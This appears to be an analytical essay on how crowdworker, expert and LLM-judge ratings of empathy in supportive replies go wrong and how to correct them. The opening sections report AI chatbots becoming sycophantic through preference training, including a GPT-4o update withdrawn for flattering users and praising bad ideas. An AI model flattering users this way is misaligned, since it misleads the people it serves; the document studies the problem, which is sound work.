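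The result does less to clear crowdworkers' ratings of blame than the paper's title suggests. The preference data for these three models came largely from other language models, so the study hardly tests the effect of human annotators' choices. Human preferences may also have influenced the models earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Chatbots wrote many of the replies in that data, and developers had trained some of those chatbots on human feedback. Annotators' preference for validation could therefore shape an older chatbot's replies and, through them, a newer model.

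One of the three models, OLMo 3, became more sycophantic on all three tests during preference training, by 2 to 4 points. Preference data can evidently add to existing sycophancy, but correcting only that data would probably leave most of it in place.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described a case in which human feedback seems to have changed a widely used chatbot. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days after users complained that the chatbot flattered them and praised bad ideas. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the withdrawal as a sign that the tension they studied already affects deployed systems.

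That May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update.

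The company's explanation is plausible, and the company knows more than outsiders do about how it trained the model. But it changed several things at once and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings also came from users reacting to replies they had asked for, not from crowdworkers scoring empathy. Users can give a thumbs-up because an answer was correct, quick or pleasant to read.

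None of these studies traces a model's behaviour to inflated empathy ratings. To test for this link, researchers could have crowdworkers and experts choose between the same pairs of supportive replies, train a reward model on each group's choices, and use each reward model to train a copy of the same chatbot. If crowdworkers are merely lenient, the two chatbots should behave much alike. If crowdworkers give extra credit for warmth or agreement, their chatbot should become more affectionate or more willing to take the user's side, without showing that it understands the user any better. This would take far more than the 200 conversations that Kumar and colleagues used, and experts' time is expensive, which may be why nobody has settled the question this way.

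## Which corrections work

A correction helps only with the kind of error it removes. The table shows what each one should do in principle.

| Correction | Random errors | Same extra points for every reply | Extra points for replies that seem well meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging more raters | Shrink | Stay | Stay |
| Giving more weight to raters who agree with others | Shrink | Stay if most raters share them | Stay if most raters share them |
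| Training raters or tightening the questions | May shrink | May shrink | May shrink |
| Having raters choose between two replies | Stay | Cancel out | Stay |
| Adjusting the crowd's average with expert ratings | Stay in individual scores | Disappear from the average | Disappear from the average, but not from individual scores |

Researchers can also replace crowdworkers with an LLM judge, which removes the crowdworkers' errors but adds its own.

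### Averaging more raters

Suppose every crowdworker tends to score a reply 0.8 points too high, and each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging n independent scores reduces the random error to 1/√n but leaves the bias at 0.8, so the typical total error is √(0.8² + 1/n).

| Raters | Random error | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
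| 3 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Using 100 raters instead of 3 costs 33 times as much and cuts the total error by only 18%. The average would also look more trustworthy than it is, because another 100 raters would give nearly the same number.

Averaging is more useful when researchers only need to rank the replies and the bias is the same for all of them. The number of raters they need depends on how well individual raters agree. If two raters' scores correlate at r, the averages of two separate panels of k raters should correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). In the study by Chi and colleagues, agreement between individual lay raters was 0.27 on soothing and 0.08 on endorsement. A correlation of 0.8 between panels would take 11 raters per panel for soothing and 46 for endorsement. Even panels of that size could both miss the same endorsements.

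Averaging the ratings of a small panel doesn't close the gap between crowdworkers and experts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that averaging in general doesn't close it, but they averaged about three people at most in a typical conversation, so their result doesn't extend to larger panels.

### Weighting raters by agreement

Some statistical models estimate how good each rater is instead of counting everyone equally. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a well-known one in 1979. Roughly, it starts by treating the majority's answers as correct, calculates how often each rater matches them, gives more weight to raters who match more often, and repeats until the answers stop changing.

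This can't detect an error that most raters share. For example, five people might mark 100 replies as dismissive or not. Ten replies are bluntly dismissive, and another 20 are dismissive in a friendly tone. Four raters judge by tone and mark only the 10 blunt replies, while the fifth judges by content and marks all 30.

| Rater | Matches the majority | Is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four who judge by tone | 100% | 80% |
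| The one who reads the words | 80% | 100% |

The model would give more weight to the four raters and less to the fifth, the only one who got every reply right. If the 20 friendly replies had been harmless and the fifth rater too strict, all five would have given the same answers they gave here, so no formula that uses only the answers can distinguish the two cases.

Like attention checks, these models can still identify raters who click at random, and some versions can adjust for one lenient rater among several strict ones. To find an error that the raters share, researchers need information from outside the group, such as expert scores for some of the same replies.

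### What an hour of training did

Training can change what raters count as empathy, so it could reduce errors that averaging doesn't remove. Sharma and colleagues thought short crowdwork tasks were unsuited to rating empathy accurately, so they trained EPITOME's eight Upwork freelancers by phone for up to an hour and gave them feedback on practice posts. The freelancers then rated one kind of empathy at a time, and agreement between pairs of raters averaged a kappa of about 0.69.

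The freelancers' agreement with the experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues was 0.70 on emotional reactions, 0.51 on explorations and 0.37 on interpretations. Even 0.37 is higher than 15 of the 18 figures for crowdworkers on the other three schemes. As far as the published accounts show, those crowdworkers had little or no training. The freelancers' result is more impressive because only one of them scored each EPITOME reply, while each score on the other schemes is an average of ratings from at least two people.

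Kumar and colleagues nevertheless write that training doesn't close the gap, citing explorations as their example. They are right about that item, on which pairs of experts agreed more closely, at 0.76. But the freelancers' agreement was 0.70 on emotional reactions, compared with 0.53 for pairs of experts, and 0.37 on interpretations, compared with 0.29. The experts' agreement on interpretations was low and therefore easy to exceed, but the general claim is still too strong, because it clearly holds for only one of the dataset's three items.

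Training may not explain the whole difference, because EPITOME also has a shorter scale and different texts. Nobody had untrained crowdworkers rate the same replies, so there is no control group.

The shortfall on explorations seems to come mostly from a difference in standards, and probably not from individual carelessness. If we treat the kappas as correlations and assume that the freelancers' 0.69 applies to this item, averaging any number of their ratings would raise their agreement with the experts from 0.51 to at most 0.61. The freelancers had learned their standards from Sharma and colleagues, while the experts had only a short briefing on EPITOME. Training by the experts might have brought the two groups closer, but it would also have passed on any mistakes the experts shared.

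Training is affordable when a few people do most of the rating. The eight freelancers labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, about 1,270 each, so an hour's training added very little to the cost of each label. Training would make much less sense for Perceived Empathy, where 1,449 annotators typically rated only one or two replies each.

### Asking what happened and where

A single score from 1 to 5 combines whether the supporter did something with how strongly they did it. If one rater gives a reply 1 for dismissing emotions and another gives it 3, the second noticed something dismissive that the first missed or didn't count. If the scores are 2 and 4, both raters noticed something dismissive and disagree only about how bad it was.

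Chi and colleagues asked raters whether endorsement was present before asking how strong it was. With separate questions, they could see that lay raters often failed to mark endorsement at all, rather than marking it too low. But no comparison group used an ordinary scale, so it's unclear whether the extra question made lay raters more accurate.

Chi and colleagues are only partly right that yes-or-no questions avoid the instability of weighted kappa when a behaviour is rare. Suppose two raters each mark 2 out of 50 replies as dismissive. Kappa is 1 if they pick the same two, 0.48 if they have one in common and slightly below 0 if they have none. One differing choice can therefore roughly halve kappa, even with yes-or-no answers. Counts of hits and false alarms, which Chi and colleagues also used, are easier to interpret, but a count based on two replies is still weak evidence.

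Asking raters to quote the words behind a score could work against the intention heuristic, because good intentions are harder to quote than a paraphrase or a question. EPITOME's freelancers had to highlight those words, and Lend an Ear's annotators had to explain their scores. The requirement didn't guarantee agreement, as the four readings of "we all wish things were different" show, but mainly helped the researchers see why people disagreed.

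A stricter version would make the score depend on the quotation. For example, raters could give a high score for "demonstrating understanding" only if they could quote words that restate what the person had said. A rater who wanted to give "you'll be fine, you're strong" a 4 would find no such words. This should also discourage raters from giving high scores just to be kind. But neither Sharma and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues compared ratings with and without the quoting step, so it is only a plausible guess that quoting improves accuracy.

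### Comparing one reply with another

Having raters choose the better of two replies cancels out leniency, but not a tendency to give extra credit for warmth. Raters also don't need to know what a 3 on a rating scale means.

Kumar and colleagues followed up their 2026 experiment, in which people had comforted a language model, using 150 of the conversations. They recruited 183 people on Prolific, gave them no training or examples, and showed each one ten pairs of conversations about the same trouble. For each pair, they asked, "Which conversation would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard?" An error had assigned one set of pairs to 34 people, so the researchers randomly kept one of those 34 people and analysed 1,500 choices by 150 people.

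An LLM judge had already scored every conversation on the six Lend an Ear questions. Adding the three supportive scores and subtracting the three unsupportive ones gives a total between −12 and 12.

| Difference in the LLM judge's total | People who chose the higher-scoring conversation | Prediction of a fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% | 51% |
| 5 points | 73% | 65% |
| 10 points | 93% | 79% |

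Untrained people were therefore good at recognising large differences but no better than chance at recognising small ones. Before any coaching, the totals had a standard deviation of 4.1, so two random conversations would differ by about 4.6 points on average. One person's choice would match the judge's order in roughly two out of three such pairs. Kumar and colleagues write that their AI coach's average benefit of 2.9 points corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons, but on their fitted curve it corresponds to about 58%.

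Combining the forced choices into a ranking helped a great deal. Each conversation appeared in about 20 comparisons, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.75 with the judge's scores and at 0.85 with a ranking based on the same kind of forced choice by an LLM.

This is encouraging, partly because the question asked people to predict how a stranger would feel, which crowdworkers had done badly in Perceived Empathy. But the benchmark was an LLM, so the experiment shows that untrained people and an LLM rank conversations similarly, not that either ranks them as experts would. Both could be responding to the same superficial qualities.

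The experiment also can't show that comparing pairs is better than scoring, because no group scored the same conversations one at a time. Twenty choices per conversation provide much more information than the three ratings typical in Lend an Ear. The best evidence for comparison itself comes from Karpinska and colleagues' study of short stories. Workers who saw GPT-2's stories next to human ones gave GPT-2 much lower relevance scores, close to the teachers'.

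Pairwise choices also give little information about what is wrong with a reply. In the conversation experiment, no single question's score difference significantly predicted whether people would agree with the judge. A developer would learn which conversation people preferred, but not whether the other had too much advice or too little validation.

Ranking many replies to the same message all at once is difficult. Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, had five counselling professionals and four LLMs judge subject lines for counselling emails. Ordering eleven at once overwhelmed the assessors, so they first sorted the subject lines into good, fair and poor, then ranked them within each group, which usually held three or four. This procedure could suit supportive replies too, and would separate good ones that all get a 5 on an ordinary scale. However, a subject line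 doesn't have to comfort anyone, so the study is evidence that the procedure is manageable, not that it improves empathy ratings. Steigerwald and Albrecht also kept only 1,233 of their 2,277 assessments after applying thresholds for agreement between assessors, and this filter wouldn't remove a mistake that most assessors shared.

### Correcting an average with expert ratings

Researchers can correct the crowd's average without knowing why it is too high. They have the crowd rate every reply and experts rate a random subset, then measure the difference between the two groups' ratings on that subset.

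Suppose the crowd's average rating is 3.8 over the whole dataset. On the subset both groups rated, the crowd's average is 3.7 and the experts' is 2.9, so the crowd is 0.8 too high by the experts' standard. The corrected average for the whole dataset is 3.8 − 0.8 = 3.0.

The subset that experts rate has to be random. If they rate only the replies that crowdworkers disagreed about, the gap between expert and crowdworker ratings may be much larger or smaller for those replies than for the rest. For questions about how recipients felt, recipients, not experts, should rate the subset.

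The crowd's ratings can help correct the experts' score of 2.9 because they were 0.1 lower on the subset than overall, which suggests that the subset happened to contain slightly worse replies. But if the crowd's scores correlate only weakly with the experts', much of that 0.1 may be noise, so it's better to add back only part of it. When both groups' scores have the same spread, the best fraction to add equals their correlation. With a correlation of 0.33, the estimate is 2.9 + 0.33 × 0.1 = 2.93.

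The next table shows the uncertainty of each estimate (its standard error, in points). It assumes 100 replies in the subset, a very large number outside it and a standard deviation of 1 point in both groups.

| Correlation with the experts | Experts alone | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

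In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the crowd's median kappa with the experts was 0.33. The correlation can't be lower than the kappa but may well be higher, which would make the crowd ratings more useful than the following figures suggest. At a correlation of 0.33, the full correction is less precise than the experts' average alone. With the partial correction, a researcher would still need 89 expert ratings to match the precision of 100 expert ratings alone, and collecting the crowd ratings could cost more than the eleven expert ratings they save.

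Correcting an average doesn't correct the individual scores, and it can mislead a developer who compares two chatbots. Suppose the crowd gives a warm chatbot an average of 4.2 and a plain one 3.6, while experts would give them 3.0 and 3.2. The crowd's average exceeds the experts' by 1.2 for the warm chatbot and 0.4 for the plain one. Subtracting the average gap of 0.8 from both crowd scores gives 3.4 and 2.8, which still wrongly ranks the warm chatbot first. The developer would need a separate expert sample for each chatbot.

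### LLM judges

An LLM judge can apply the same written criteria to thousands of replies for a fraction of what an expert would cost. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a guide to empathic communication, three conversations scored by experts, and the question to answer. Its median kappa with the experts was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the crowd.

The crowdworkers didn't have that guide, which recommends, for instance, validating feelings before solving problems and says that reassurance like "You'll be fine!" does less than acknowledging someone's fear. Crowdworkers who had read it might have scored such reassurance lower too. Some examples in the guide also closely resemble a Lend an Ear conversation in the supplement, with the same opening remark about feeling detached and the same detail about giving up yoga. So the study doesn't show how much of Gemini's lead came from the model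 and how much from better instructions.

Gemini did worst on dismissing emotions, where its kappa with the experts was 0.17, compared with 0.49 between two experts. A supplementary table gives results for Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each with two kinds of prompt, and none of the six kappas for this question is above 0.14. The three models agreed with each other fairly well on every question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.51, so combining their ratings would not have fixed their disagreement with the experts. This is a serious weakness because a developer would particularly want to catch dismissive replies.

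Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably improve their agreement with the experts. Gemini's agreement rose on ten questions, fell on ten and didn't change on one.

The LLM's average scores usually fell between the experts' and the crowd's, so LLM judges can inflate empathy scores too. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) measured this inflation in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, using 1,000 messages from counselling datasets, each with one human reply and nine replies from different language models. Three people with psychiatric training and four LLM judges scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including empathy.

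| Judge | Empathy score compared with the human experts | Agreement on the order of the models (95% interval) | Agreement on the actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +0.58 | 0.88 (0.48 to 0.95) | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.64 | 0.91 (0.43 to 0.96) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.70 | 0.84 (0.40 to 0.92) | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | +0.82 | 0.84 (0.33 to 0.89) | 0.29 |

(Both kinds of agreement are intraclass correlations. The first ignores a constant difference between judge and experts, while the second counts it as disagreement.)

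The judges scored empathy much too high by the experts' standard but ranked the models in roughly the right order. A sample of expert ratings could correct the high scores, and Badawi and colleagues say that calibration can deal with consistent bias. They still recommend closer human oversight for empathy because the intervals are so wide. With only nine models to rank, agreement on their order could be anywhere from poor to excellent.

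Those correlations also describe each model's average over 1,000 messages, which hides errors on individual replies. Badawi and colleagues also report the mean squared error. Subtracting the squared bias from it shows how much error would remain if the average were corrected perfectly. For all four judges, the typical error on a single empathy score would still be 0.85 to 0.90 points. A developer could perhaps use such a judge to compare chatbots but shouldn't rely on it to decide whether a particular reply is a 3 or a 4.

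Some of that remaining error probably comes from the experts, who can also rush. They spent 5 to 10 minutes reading each message with its ten replies and giving 70 scores, or 4 to 9 seconds per score, including the reading.

Newer LLM judges have done better on a difficult task. In the September 2026 study by Chi and colleagues, both judges agreed with the trained raters' average at a kappa of 0.63 or higher, even on endorsement. The researchers chose replies to cover a wide range of endorsement scores, which tends to raise kappa, so agreement on ordinary replies may be lower. On all three groups of behaviours, the judges agreed more with each other than with the experts. This may partly reflect noise in the experts' scores, but the two models may also share some mistakes. Chi and colleagues warn that LLM judges may have the same blind spots as the LLMs whose replies they rate.

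An LLM judge and a group of experts can also agree on the overall winner without agreeing on individual replies. In *Mind Companion*, Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026) compared language models' replies with what therapists had said in real sessions. An LLM judge and 11 psychotherapists both rated GPT-5.2's replies above the human therapists'. A judge that favoured polished writing could have produced the same ranking, so this is weaker evidence than agreement reply by reply.

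For now, the most defensible way to use an LLM judge is together with a sample of expert ratings for each question. If the judge's scores correlate with the experts' at 0.60, 64 expert ratings give the precision of 100. If the correlation is 0.17, the same value as the kappa Gemini reached on dismissing emotions, the researcher still needs 97.
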